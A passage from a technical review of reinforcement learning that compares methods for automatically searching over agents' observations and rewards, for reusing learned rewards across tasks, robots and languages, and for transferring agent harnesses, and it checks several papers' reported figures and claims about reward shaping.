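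It's less clear how much the repeated rounds contribute. In the original Eureka experiments, two rounds of 16 candidates beat one round of 32. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reran Eureka on ten manipulation tasks with 16 candidates in total, divided into anywhere from one to 16 rounds. The number of rounds made little difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three. Feedback seems to help mainly when the first attempts fail.

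Researchers are still working on reward-only search. *R²E* (2026) divides the search among three specialised roles, and *EvoNav* (2026) applies evolutionary search to robot navigation. All these systems take the agent's observations as given. Ma and colleagues partly justify this by suggesting that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. Searching for φ is needed only when people don't know which variables matter.

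### Letting the search change the observations

In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write two functions. One uses the state to compute extra features that the agent receives along with its original input. The other uses those features to compute a bonus that the agent receives on top of the task's own reward. The table shows success rates with the extra features alone, the bonus alone, and both.

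| Task | Original interface | Extra features only | Bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object to a target | 7% | 78% | 6% | 91% |
| Four-legged robot crosses an open maze | 0% | 0% | 15% | 17% |

The agent needed better observations on the pushing task and a better reward on the maze. In each case, improving only the other component did not help.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether these functions, which they had found using an algorithm called TD3, would help other learners. They reused the functions unchanged with PPO and SAC. On the pushing task, PPO's success rate rose from 6% to 81% and SAC's from 6% to 59%. On a hammering task, SAC reached 89%, but PPO stayed below 1%.

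In *LERO*, Wei, Shan and Li (2025) evolved both observations and rewards for teams of agents that have to spread out over a set of landmarks. In one task, the share of landmarks covered rose from 24% to 75%. Their tests of each part alone suggest that whether observations or rewards limit performance depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. In a second task, QMIX improved by 28% with new observations and not at all with a new reward, while VDN benefited more from the new reward.

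Both systems build on observations the environment already provides. Jaswal and colleagues' LIMEN discards the original observations and reward and writes new ones from the simulator's full state. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had searched jointly over programs for observations and rewards in this way. LERO comes close, so LIMEN is new mainly in starting from the full state. *Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* searches over observations and actions instead.

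### How LIMEN searches

LIMEN's objective has two levels:

I* = arg max over (φ, R) of E_ξ[F(A_RL(M_I))]

The inner level trains a policy on one candidate interface. The outer level looks for the interface whose trained policies score best on F. There is no gradient from F back to the text of a program, so the outer level works by trial and error:

1. Choose a parent interface from an archive. Put its code and success rate into a prompt, with the task description, other good interfaces and the error messages of recent failures.
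2. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for two Python functions. One turns the simulator's state into at most 512 numbers. The other computes a reward from the state, the action and the next state.
3. Run both functions and reject them if they crash or return output of the wrong shape.
4. On the gridworld tasks, train an agent briefly and drop the candidate if its success rate stays below a threshold of 1% to 5%.
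5. Train three agents from random weights and average their success rates.
6. File the interface in the archive, and go back to step 1.

The archive is a grid whose axes are the number of observation features and the size of the reward program, measured by the nodes in its syntax tree. Each cell keeps only its best interface. A ten-feature interface that succeeds 30% of the time therefore stays in the archive even if a 200-feature one reaches 50%, and it may be the better starting point. The search picks 70% of parents from the whole archive, favouring high scores, and the rest at random from one of several sub-populations.

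Jaswal and colleagues didn't test the archive separately, so its contribution is unknown. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear benefit from adding either a larger population or separate sub-populations to simpler reward searches, although the strongest of the six published methods it compared uses sub-populations. The paper's software includes a version of LIMEN, but the comparison does not.

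A full search evaluates 30 candidates and can require up to 90 full training runs. According to the main text, this takes 1 to 3 GPU hours for a gridworld task and 6 to 7 for a robot task, and the language model costs $3 to $11. The supplement's table gives lower figures of 0.4 to 1.1 hours, 3.6 to 5.6 hours, and $1.94 to $5.61. The GPU times are short because the simulators run thousands of copies of each environment in parallel on one GPU. A task without such a simulator would need far more compute time.

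### Results on five tasks

The best of 30 candidates, each scored on three training runs, probably scored highest partly by luck. Jaswal and colleagues therefore retrained the winning interface for each task with ten new random seeds.

| Task | What counts as success | Score during search | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Pick up a blue pyramid in a 9-by-9 grid | 99% | 99% |
| Medium | Put a yellow pyramid next to a green square | 97% | 99% |
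| Hard | Pick up a pyramid, which turns into a ball, and put the ball next to a hexagon, in a grid with four rooms | 76% | 85% |
| Go1 | A four-legged robot stays up and near its starting point despite pushes | 55% | 48% |
| Panda | A robot arm follows a moving target with an average error under 2 cm | 67% | 45% |

The gridworld agents trained for longer the second time, which may explain why their scores stayed about the same or rose. The robots trained for the same number of steps as before, and the arm's score fell by 22 percentage points. The right-hand column is the fairer estimate of how useful an interface is to someone who reuses it.

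A baseline with raw observations and a reward only for success failed on everything except Easy. Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches that changed only one part of the interface. Reward-only search reached 19% on Medium and 1% on Hard, but 70% on Panda. Observation-only search, which kept the success-only reward, reached 100% on Easy and 99% on Medium but 0% on Panda. An untrained arm rarely keeps its average distance from the target within 2 cm over a whole episode, so it gets no reward to learn from, however good its observations are.

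The best argument for joint search is that it was the only version that never failed completely. But the paper's claim that it "consistently achieves higher performance" is wrong. Searching over observations or rewards alone did at least as well on three of the five tasks, and on Panda reward-only search won by 25 points. Jaswal and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the evolved observations and suggest penalising the number of features. Joint search is a useful safeguard for people who don't know which part of their interface is the problem. If they do know, searching over that part alone is probably better.

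The gridworld failures of reward-only search also have two possible explanations. The default observation is a 7-by-7 view around the agent, while the evolved programs scan the entire grid for objects. The paper elsewhere describes the reward-only agent's input as raw simulator state, but if the agent had only the default view, better observations may have helped by revealing more of the grid. Jaswal and colleagues instead credit the way the evolved features express relations between objects. Giving the reward-only agent the whole grid, unprocessed, would distinguish between the two explanations.

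The results of joint search also depend on luck. In five repeated searches on each gridworld task, success ranged from 97% to 100% on Easy and from 87% to 100% on Medium. On Hard, two searches reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stalled below 10%. The 85% in the table comes from retraining the winner of the best search. The single failed reward-only search on Hard is weak evidence against searching for rewards alone, because joint search usually failed there too. The reward-only failure on Medium is stronger evidence, because joint search succeeded there every time.

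If each search on Hard has a 40% chance of success, three independent searches have a 78% chance of producing at least one good interface. At the supplement's rates, they would cost about $17 and take about two and a half GPU hours. The 78% is a rough estimate because the 40% comes from only five searches, but anyone using LIMEN on a difficult task should probably plan to run it several times.

Jaswal and colleagues tested whether the feedback loop helped by asking the language model for 30 independent interfaces per task, with the same task prompt but no feedback. These averaged 2.1% on Medium, 0.8% on Hard, 21.5% on Go1 and 10.9% on Panda. Even the best of the 30 fell far short of the evolved interface on all four tasks. This is stronger evidence for iteration than the reward-only studies provide, and it fits the pattern that feedback helps most where first attempts fail.

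Several other statements in the paper conflict with its numbers:

- The analysis gives reward-only search 2% on Medium and 4% on Hard, where the main results give 19% and 1%. One pair may come from the search and the other from retraining, but the paper doesn't label them.
- One sentence has observation-only search outperforming joint search on Panda, where it scored 0%. Jaswal and colleagues must mean reward-only search.
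- The feature tables for Easy and Medium add up to 169 and 99 features, while the stated totals are 174 and 102.

None of this changes the overall conclusions, but anyone who wants to reuse an interface should take it from the released code rather than rebuild it from the paper's tables.

### What an evolved interface looks like

The Medium interface is a good example because the task is simple: fetch the pyramid and put it down beside the square. Let a, p and q be the positions of the agent, the pyramid and the square, and H the size of the grid. The observation program first searches the grid for both objects. Its output includes:

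- The offsets (p − a)/H, (q − a)/H and (q − p)/H, which say where each thing is relative to the others, and the three distances between them.
- Three phase indicators, each 0 or 1, for "still looking for the pyramid", "carrying it" and "done".
- The nearest free cell next to the square, which the program finds by checking all four neighbours.
- A 5-by-5 view of the agent's surroundings.

The first two items express the structure of the task, so the agent doesn't have to discover that there are two stages or which object matters in each. The third item goes further by doing part of the planning. Once the agent has the pyramid, φ specifies where to put it.

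The reward program follows the same stages:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The pyramid ends up next to the square | +10 |
| The agent picks up the pyramid | +2 |
| The agent moves while looking for the pyramid | 2 × the reduction in its distance to the pyramid |
| The agent moves while carrying the pyramid | 3 × the reduction in its distance to the square |
| The agent first gets next to the square | +2 |
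| The agent faces a valid spot to put the pyramid down | +0.5 |
| The agent puts the pyramid down in a valid spot | +3 |
| The agent puts it down anywhere else | −1.5 |

No term in the program refers to a button. The program compares the states before and after the step, like the formula version of the shaping reward in the corridor, so it would still work if someone relabelled the controls. It also identifies objects by colour and shape wherever they are, so it doesn't depend on one layout. Readers can check these properties because the code is readable, and they can also find mistakes. For example, the printed reward function for Easy rewards the agent on every step it faces the pyramid, even if the agent never picks it up.

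The arm's reward uses the same idea of guidance at several distances. With d as the distance to the target in metres, its main part is

0.6 exp(−½(d/0.02)²) + 0.3 exp(−½(d/0.05)²) + 0.1 exp(−½(d/0.15)²)

At 10 cm from the target, the first term is almost zero, but the other two still add up to about 0.12 and increase as the arm gets closer. At 2 cm, the total is about 0.74. With the success-only reward, an arm at 10 cm would get no signal about which way to move.

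The arm's observation program predicts the target's position up to 1.6 seconds ahead, which requires the formula for the target's path. The simulator state supplies the path's frequencies and phases but not its size, so the program presumably has the size written in as a constant, although the language model was instructed in its prompt not to hardcode such values. If the path became larger, these predictions would be wrong. This may be one reason a larger path hurt the arm more than a faster target did when Jaswal and colleagues retrained agents under altered conditions.

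For Go1, the search changed the structure of the reward. An early version rewarded the robot for staying near its starting point only if it was upright, so a robot that was falling over got little guidance about where to go. A later version removed that condition, and success rose from 32% to 55%. It also added observation features, so the reward change may not account for the whole increase.

### What the search depends on

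LIMEN can use any variable in the simulator. Go1's observations include the force of the current push, which a real robot would need a special sensor to measure. LERO divides the information sensibly. Its observation programs use only what each agent has observed, while its rewards, which only the trainer has to compute, may use the whole state. In DrEureka, the policy also used inputs that the real robot could measure, such as joint positions and velocities. LIMEN could impose the same limit by giving the observation program only the variables that the real robot's sensors provide.

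The search also needs a trustworthy success metric, because it will keep whatever scores well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports several policies that scored well but behaved badly. Among 67 policies trained to walk or crawl on a simulated humanoid, 9 earned at least 75% of the benchmark's score, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons at one point. Only two people, both authors of the paper, rated the policies, but confirming these failures doesn't require a large panel. LIMEN's metric for the arm measures only tracking error. Nothing in the selection process penalises jerky motion, and the evolved reward penalises it only slightly.

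A good metric does not ensure that the search recovers the task's own reward. The same benchmark study measured how far each generated reward was from the human-designed one, using a distance that ignores potential shaping. On ten manipulation tasks, Eureka's rewards were at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and further rounds did not bring them closer. A smaller distance was not associated with a better score. The generated rewards are internal rewards, so they may suit only the learner used in the search. LIMEN used one PPO configuration per task throughout, so both φ and R may be tuned to it. Wang and colleagues' results with PPO and SAC are encouraging on this point, but they come from a different system.

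LIMEN varies details such as the arm's target path between episodes, but unlike the original optimal reward problem, it scores each candidate under one set of physical conditions. It can therefore select an interface that works only under those conditions. Someone who plans to reuse the result could train every candidate in several versions of the environment and average F over them. With three versions, training would take about three times as long, but still less than a day on one GPU for the robot tasks here.

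## Reusing learned rewards across objects, robot bodies and languages

LIMEN searches for an interface that works in one environment. Other researchers have trained reward functions specifically for reuse with new objects, robot bodies or languages. Many of their experiments improve an existing policy, which is usually easier than training one from random weights. These experiments still show whether the reward gives useful feedback in new conditions.

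### New objects

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, trained new policies from scratch on objects that had played no part in learning the reward. Their simulated robots do tasks with several stages. To pick up an object and place it, for example, the robot has to grasp it, bring it to the goal and then hold still. An engineer writes a short yes-or-no test for each stage, called a stage indicator, and the method learns a reward that guides the robot within each stage:

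1. Train a policy on the source objects and label every attempt with the furthest stage it reached.
2. For each stage k, train a discriminator D_k to separate attempts that got past stage k from attempts that didn't.
3. Reward the robot for the state s′ it reaches, using R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k(s′)), where k is the stage of s′.
4. Freeze the discriminators and use this reward to train a new policy on new objects.

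The tanh function keeps the guidance between −⅓ and ⅓, so the reward is always higher in a later stage than in an earlier one. Unlike AIRL's discriminator, these discriminators always have successes and failures to compare, however good the policy becomes.

Mu and colleagues learned rewards on 74 pick-and-place objects, 10 faucets and 4 cabinet doors, then used them to train new agents on about 1,600 objects, 50 faucets and 6 doors. For pick-and-place and faucets, the learned reward worked about as well as the benchmark's hand-written one. They don't report the same for doors, but the learned reward beat one that only counted stages on all three tasks. Two other learned rewards produced no successes on any task. The hand-written door reward had taken its designers over a month and had more than 20 settings to tune, while the stage indicators took seven lines of code.

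A reward could work well on the source objects and still not be reusable on new ones. A GAIL reward combined with stage indicators and a DrS reward learned without them both produced policies about as good as those from full DrS on the source objects, but neither could train new agents on new objects.

The stage indicators also have to work in the target environment during training, much like the event detectors that connect an automaton to a new environment. A simulator can report whether both fingers are touching a handle, but a real robot would need touch sensors or a camera system to detect this.

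### Why keep a reward when there is already a policy?

Mu and colleagues argue for reusing a learned reward rather than the policy trained along with it. When the dynamics change, the reward can guide the training of a new policy, while the old policy may adapt less efficiently. In their example, an agent starts in the bottom room of a map and must pass through gates to reach a goal in the top room. The learned reward favoured moving up and going through any gate next to the agent. When they moved the gates, new agents trained on this reward solved the map, while agents trained on a success-only reward did poorly. They say that the old policy would have failed, but they compared only rewards and did not test that policy.

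When they fine-tuned the old policy on new objects, it improved quickly at first with every reward they tried. The learned reward gave the best final result, slightly ahead of the hand-written one. Keeping both the policy and the reward therefore worked well here, which fits the earlier advice to try fine-tuning before starting again.

Their theoretical argument has a weakness. They show that in small deterministic environments, a learned reward over states and actions is highest for the best actions, so an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. This makes learning easy, but it also means the reward contains the old policy, like the corridor table that rewards pressing right. The main robot experiments reduce this risk by rewarding the state the robot reaches.

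Mu and colleagues also changed the dynamics directly by increasing the damping in Half-Cheetah's front leg joints by a factor of 1.5. New agents did about as well with the learned reward as with the hand-written one. However, success during reward learning meant scoring over 4,800 on the hand-written reward, so this experiment needed a good reward to begin with.

### A frozen reward on a real robot arm

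In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reused a reward on a real Franka robot arm. Their system, FLORA, learns a reward from five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the objects in three dimensions, expresses their positions relative to the objects, and passes them to a short program that estimates progress. A language model writes the program, and a separate optimiser sets its numerical constants. The reward combines a signal for success, the change in estimated progress, as in potential shaping, and bonuses for reaching milestones.

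The researchers learned a reward for opening a box, froze it, and then trained the arm for 30 minutes under each of five changes. The table shows successes out of 20 trials. ReWiND, the comparison method, is a neural network that estimates progress from video and an instruction.

| Change | Success-only reward | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by 5 cm along each axis | 0 | 10 | 20 |
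| Position shifted by 10 cm along each axis | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by about 45° | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The success-only reward had also failed on the original box after an hour, so its zeros are little evidence of how the changes affected learning. ReWiND had succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on the original box after 20 minutes and in all 20 after 40 minutes. Because of the 30-minute limit, the results in the table depend on learning speed as well as whether the reward is right, and ReWiND might have caught up in some rows given more time. Xu and colleagues also gave the learner five demonstrations of opening the box, so the arm didn't learn entirely from scratch.

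### New robot bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a reward could transfer between four simulated robot bodies that sweep three pieces of debris into a zone. Three of the bodies are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a gripper with two arms and an extra action for opening and closing them. The long stick can sweep up all the debris at once, while the gripper often moves one piece at a time and takes more than twice as long.

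They trained an image encoder φ on videos of three bodies and kept the fourth for testing. Training picks a frame from one video, finds the most similar moment in another, and then finds the moment in the first video most similar to that. The encoder learns to make this round trip end where it started, which encourages it to represent progress through the task rather than the shape of the body. The reward is

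r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average encoding of the videos' final frames and κ sets the scale. The policy takes positions and distances as input instead of φ's output, so only the reward transfers.

Zakka and colleagues repeated this with each body held out in turn, training new policies from random weights with five seeds. The policies learned considerably faster with the researchers' reward than with the other learned rewards, and in some cases faster than with the true success-only reward. They also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm, which learned faster than with the environment's own reward. They had not yet trained a policy on a real robot.

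### General-purpose robot reward models

Since then, researchers have trained large models to score videos of many robots doing many tasks. A typical model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates progress or success. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods for building or testing such evaluators.

Ranking recorded videos well is weak evidence that a reward can train a policy. A common test checks whether the score rises during a successful video, but any score that increases with time would pass. When Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a neural network, the score's correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99, while its agreement with the correct ranking of successful, partly successful and random runs fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real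 robots. The final scores from the best evaluators identified successful runs well, but most evaluators' scores tracked elapsed time even when the robot made no progress or undid its work. None of the evaluators indicated when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the run.

Training a policy is a stronger test of a learned reward. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a model that scores each finished attempt from 1 to 5. Most of the available videos show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing videos with the wrong instructions or cutting videos short. They then used the frozen model to improve an existing policy for a WidowX arm on two tasks, in settings absent from the training data.

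*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on over a million recordings, including many failures. The model learns to estimate progress in individual videos and to judge which of two videos shows the better attempt at the task. The paper used it to improve π₀, a general robot policy, on a Franka arm. The table shows both papers' success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Policy before training | Reused reward | Other rewards |
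|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | RoboReward: 50% | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5: 10%; human: 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | RoboReward: 80% | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5: 45%; human: 90% |
| One-stage task | 20% | Robometer: 85% | RoboReward: 55% |
| Two-stage task | 20% | Robometer: 70% | RoboReward: 20% |

In the bottom two rows, RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The researchers describe Robometer's success rate as 2.5 times RoboReward's, which is the average of the two ratios, but pooling the tasks gives about 2.1. They also used the smaller version of RoboReward, which is less accurate on RoboReward's own benchmark than the version Lee and colleagues used on the robot.

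These experiments changed the task or the scene but used types of robot that were well represented in public data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on the SO-101, an arm absent from its training data. They trained policies on a fixed set of good and poor demonstrations labelled by Robometer, RoboReward or a success-only reward. On two tasks, the policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. This is direct evidence of reuse on a new body, although the good demonstrations on that body also contributed to the policies' success. The absolute success rates are probably optimistic because they come from the best training checkpoint for each reward.

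In simulation, the researchers used rewards from a smaller version of Robometer to train policies from scratch on two tasks it hadn't seen. These policies needed a quarter to a half as much experience as policies trained on a success-only reward. The researchers had chosen tasks that the success-only reward could eventually solve, so Robometer's rewards shortened training rather than improving final performance.

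*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reverse of interface transfer, with a new goal in a familiar environment. The method starts with about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the target environment, then fine-tunes a policy on a new task there. The paper reports twice the success of competing methods in simulation and a fivefold improvement in a real two-armed robot's pretrained policy.

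*RoboScape-R* (2025) shows that a reward can score a successful run sensibly yet fail to train a policy that succeeds. In an unfamiliar scene, both a rule-based reward and a reward from a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) gave sensible scores to a successful run, but only the policy trained with the world-model reward succeeded there.

### Rewards learned in another language

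Developers often adjust a language model using a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score responses. These judgements are expensive to collect in every language, so in *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it to improve a language model in another.

They tested summarisation in six languages and dialogue in three. In each case, they started with a model already trained on example responses in the target language. They then used the foreign reward model in one of two ways. The simpler, best-of-n, generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training anything. The other uses reinforcement learning to maximise

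E[r(x, y) − β(log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x))]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The β term discourages large changes from the starting model. Wu and colleagues used both methods for summarisation but only best-of-n for dialogue, where reinforcement learning didn't work well.

Human judges compared the results with the starting model's responses, so 50% would mean no improvement. In the best cases, they preferred the new responses more than 70% of the time. For summarisation, best-of-n with a foreign reward model won 58.8% of comparisons across all 30 pairs of different languages, as judged by another language model. Translating the human-judged examples and training a new reward model in the target language gave 57.5%. The advantage is small, but reusing one reward model avoids training a separate one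 for each language.

Sometimes a foreign reward model worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to overrate certain words. A model writing in Spanish can exploit this flaw in a Spanish reward model, but it rarely writes the words that an English reward model overrates. As evidence, they found that word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores from same-language reward models and 63% for foreign ones, but this difference is too small to confirm the explanation.

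Wu and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on target-language data did not reliably predict which source languages would produce the best results (the rank correlation was about 0.1). In simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. But they compared checkpoints and a base model on the same set of tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues compared reward models trained on different languages and data. Accuracy may be a good way to choose among versions of one reward model but not a good way to choose the source of the reward.

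Later, *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) also found that preferences learned in English helped in most other languages without new human judgements, but the benefit shrank in languages the model initially knew less well. Wu and colleagues had tested only languages with relatively plentiful data, and they expected worse transfer where good answers depend on culture.

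These experiments change the reward model's inputs but barely change the dynamics. The language model writes a response and gets one score, so there is no equivalent of a slippery floor or reversed controls. The experiments show that a reward model can still work after a large change in its inputs, which is different from working under new dynamics.

### Reusing an agent's scaffold with another model

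A language model that works as an agent needs a harness, or scaffold, made up of the prompts, tools and control code that determine what information it gets and what it can do. In 2026, several groups searched for better harnesses automatically and then tried them with other language models. This resembles interface reuse because the harness stays fixed while the agent changes, but a harness also includes actions, and nobody retrains the new model to use it.

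Changing the agent is a different test from changing the environment. It can show that a harness isn't fitted to one model's habits, but not that the harness would work on different tasks. Similarly, a robot reward that works with two learning algorithms may still fail on a slippery floor.

Three of the papers report gains with new models:

- *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. All five of the other model configurations tested also improved. With GPT-5.4 itself, the gain was 7.3 percentage points at the reasoning setting used in the search, but only 2.3 points at a lower and a higher setting, which is about two tasks.
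- *MemoHarness* (2026) took a harness found with GPT-5.3-Codex and applied it unchanged to six other models. Success rates on Terminal-Bench rose by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. The paper cautions that this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the changes are more than prompt tricks for one model.
- *AutoSaddler* (2026) moved a harness from Claude Opus 4.6 to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on a benchmark called GAIA2. Success rose from 30.0% to 35.6%. Harnesses from two competing methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, reached only 31.4% and 30.2%.

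*VERSE* (2026) found less encouraging results when it took ten harnesses developed with a small model and tested them on a new model. The average gain was close to zero. This is consistent with the weak results for the competing methods in *AutoSaddler*, and it suggests that the successful transfer of one method's harness shouldn't be taken as typical.

One of the ten harnesses did help a Qwen model fix software, apparently because it included an editing tool that avoided errors with quotation marks in shell commands. Many models make these errors, and the Qwen model used the tool in all 108 test runs. Another harness, which corrected habits specific to the small model, did not transfer.

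The editing tool's value also depended on the environment. On Terminal-Bench, the agent's edits didn't pass through the same quoting step, so the tool had no such error to prevent and brought no comparable gain. *Agentic Harness Engineering* found a related problem when it changed the tasks instead of the model. Two competing methods had added lessons from Terminal-Bench to the agent's prompts. On SWE-bench-verified, a set of software-repair tasks, both did worse than the original harness and used 11% to 29% more tokens.

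## When a reused specification no longer describes the task

The Terminal-Bench lessons did harm on the software-repair tasks even though they were transferred word for word. Similarly, a reward function can run in the target environment and return plausible rewards, yet an agent that maximises them no longer does what the designer wanted. This can happen because shaping terms have the source environment's dynamics built in, or for reasons unrelated to the dynamics.

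### A reward written for the situations its designer had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it, and the shortest route may lead straight through it.

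Alice's reward was good enough for every choice the robot faced in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose to treat it as evidence about what she wants, and not as the definition. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let f(ξ) count the features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and let the reward be a weighted sum w · f(ξ). If the true weights are w* and Alice wrote w̃, the assumption is

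P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · f(ξ)])

The expectation covers the trajectories that a robot optimising w̃ would follow in the training environment, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w*. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written and summing over all of them, so the researchers approximate it. In one version, the robot runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour w̃ produces in training.

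No training trajectory crosses lava, so the true weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect Alice's choice. The robot therefore can't learn the weight from her choice and keeps its prior belief about lava.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. One path crosses a single lava cell and is otherwise worth 5, while a detour is worth 3. On average the lava path is still worth 5, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot pick the trajectory with the best worst case instead:

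ξ* = arg max_ξ min_i w_i · f(ξ)

where the w_i are samples from the inferred distribution. The lava path could be worth −5, so the robot takes the detour. In practice, it helped to take the worst case separately at each step, because then no single sample has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. The method also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a feature makes no difference to ordinary planning, but it can change which option has the best worst case. Measuring features relative to their average in training worked best.

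The researchers tested this on grid maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava in the test. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, the cautious planner reliably avoided the lava. It also handled a test in which lava matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other, although the two sensors had always agreed in training. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw numbers per cell, with no feature for lava. The method still worked well if Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse if a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the robot then had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on those labels. The labels are a non-linear function of the raw numbers, which made it harder to work out which parts of the reward were uncertain.

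A drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. A pot of gold that never appeared in training has the same uncertain weight as lava, so the robot walks around it. The method also requires repeated planning, and it can only find the true reward if something close to it is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the better use of the uncertainty will be to ask the designer. Someone reusing a reward can do that without the mathematics, by listing what is present in the target but never varied in the source and asking what each item should be worth.

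Here the reward curve in the target looks normal because the reward doesn't measure damage. The success metric F drops if it counts damaged robots. But if Alice wrote F with the same maps in mind, as "reaches the target in time", F looks normal too. Watching the robot can reveal the problem with lava, but some failures are harder to see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people's ratings of whether a policy had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with benchmark scores on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on assistive tasks and 0.26 on humanoid ones. Success in the last two groups often depends on quantities that are hard to judge from a video, such as contact force.

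### A reward that worked because the learner was weak

LIMEN's reward for picking up a pyramid has a different problem, which exists even in the source. As printed, it gives the agent 10 for the pickup and 1 for every step on which it faces the pyramid, and deducts 0.005 per step. Smaller terms reward getting closer. Episodes last up to 80 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that stands in front of the pyramid for a whole episode earns

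0.995 × (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 55

An agent in the same position that picks up the pyramid immediately earns about 10. Jaswal and colleagues write that the shaping makes the task smoother "while preserving the correct optimal policy", but this is wrong for the reward as printed. The other two gridworld rewards have the same flaw, because they give 0.5 for every step when the agent faces a valid spot to put its object down.

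| Task | Finish at once | Stand ready for a whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (pick up the pyramid) | 10 | 55 |
| Medium (put it next to the square) | 13 | 28 |
| Hard (put the ball next to the hexagon) | 20 | 48 |

The agents nonetheless succeeded in 99% of episodes on Easy. One possible reason is that an agent can loiter and still succeed. An agent that faces the pyramid until the last step and then picks it up earns about 59, and the episode counts as a success. The observations include progress through the episode, so an agent could learn the timing.

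Whether this is the best policy depends on how the training code treats the time limit. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a widely used reinforcement learning library, distinguishes a limit that belongs to the task from one that interrupts it. If the learner treats the limit as an interruption, it values facing the pyramid at 0.995/0.01 = 99.5, as though it could do so forever, and the best policy never picks the pyramid up. With the same reward, a perfect optimiser could therefore score anywhere from near 100% to 0% on F, depending on a setting that is in neither φ nor R.

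These figures assume that a pickup ends the episode. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the library behind these tasks, mentions that agents get more trials if they solve a task faster, which suggests that a pickup does end the episode. If it doesn't, the best policy is to keep picking the pyramid up and putting it down, for a return of about 305.

A likelier explanation for the 99% is that training was too short for the agents to find any of this. The final runs on Easy lasted 2 million steps, but the learner collected them from 8,192 copies of the environment, 16 steps at a time, so it had only about 15 batches of data to learn from. Loitering also becomes worthwhile only late in training, when the agent is more skilled. Waiting one more step beats picking up the pyramid only if the agent expects to earn more than about 9.1 from then on. A clumsy agent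 that may turn away or wander off can expect less than that, so it should take the 10 immediately. An agent that would reliably pick up the pyramid on the next step gains about 0.9 by waiting, and this small incentive is present at every step.

If this is right, a stronger algorithm or a longer run could score worse on F, or at least take much longer to make each pickup. Nobody seems to have tested this. The printed code is also abridged, and the full program may, for example, give the facing bonus only when the agent first turns towards the pyramid. Anyone reusing this reward should check the released code, then train for ten times as long and see whether the time to pickup grows. The reward is easy to repair by replacing the bonus with γf(s′) − f(s), where f is 1 when the agent faces the pyramid and 0 otherwise. This is potential shaping. Turning towards the pyramid still earns about 1,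 but each step the agent then stands facing it gives a reward of −0.01.

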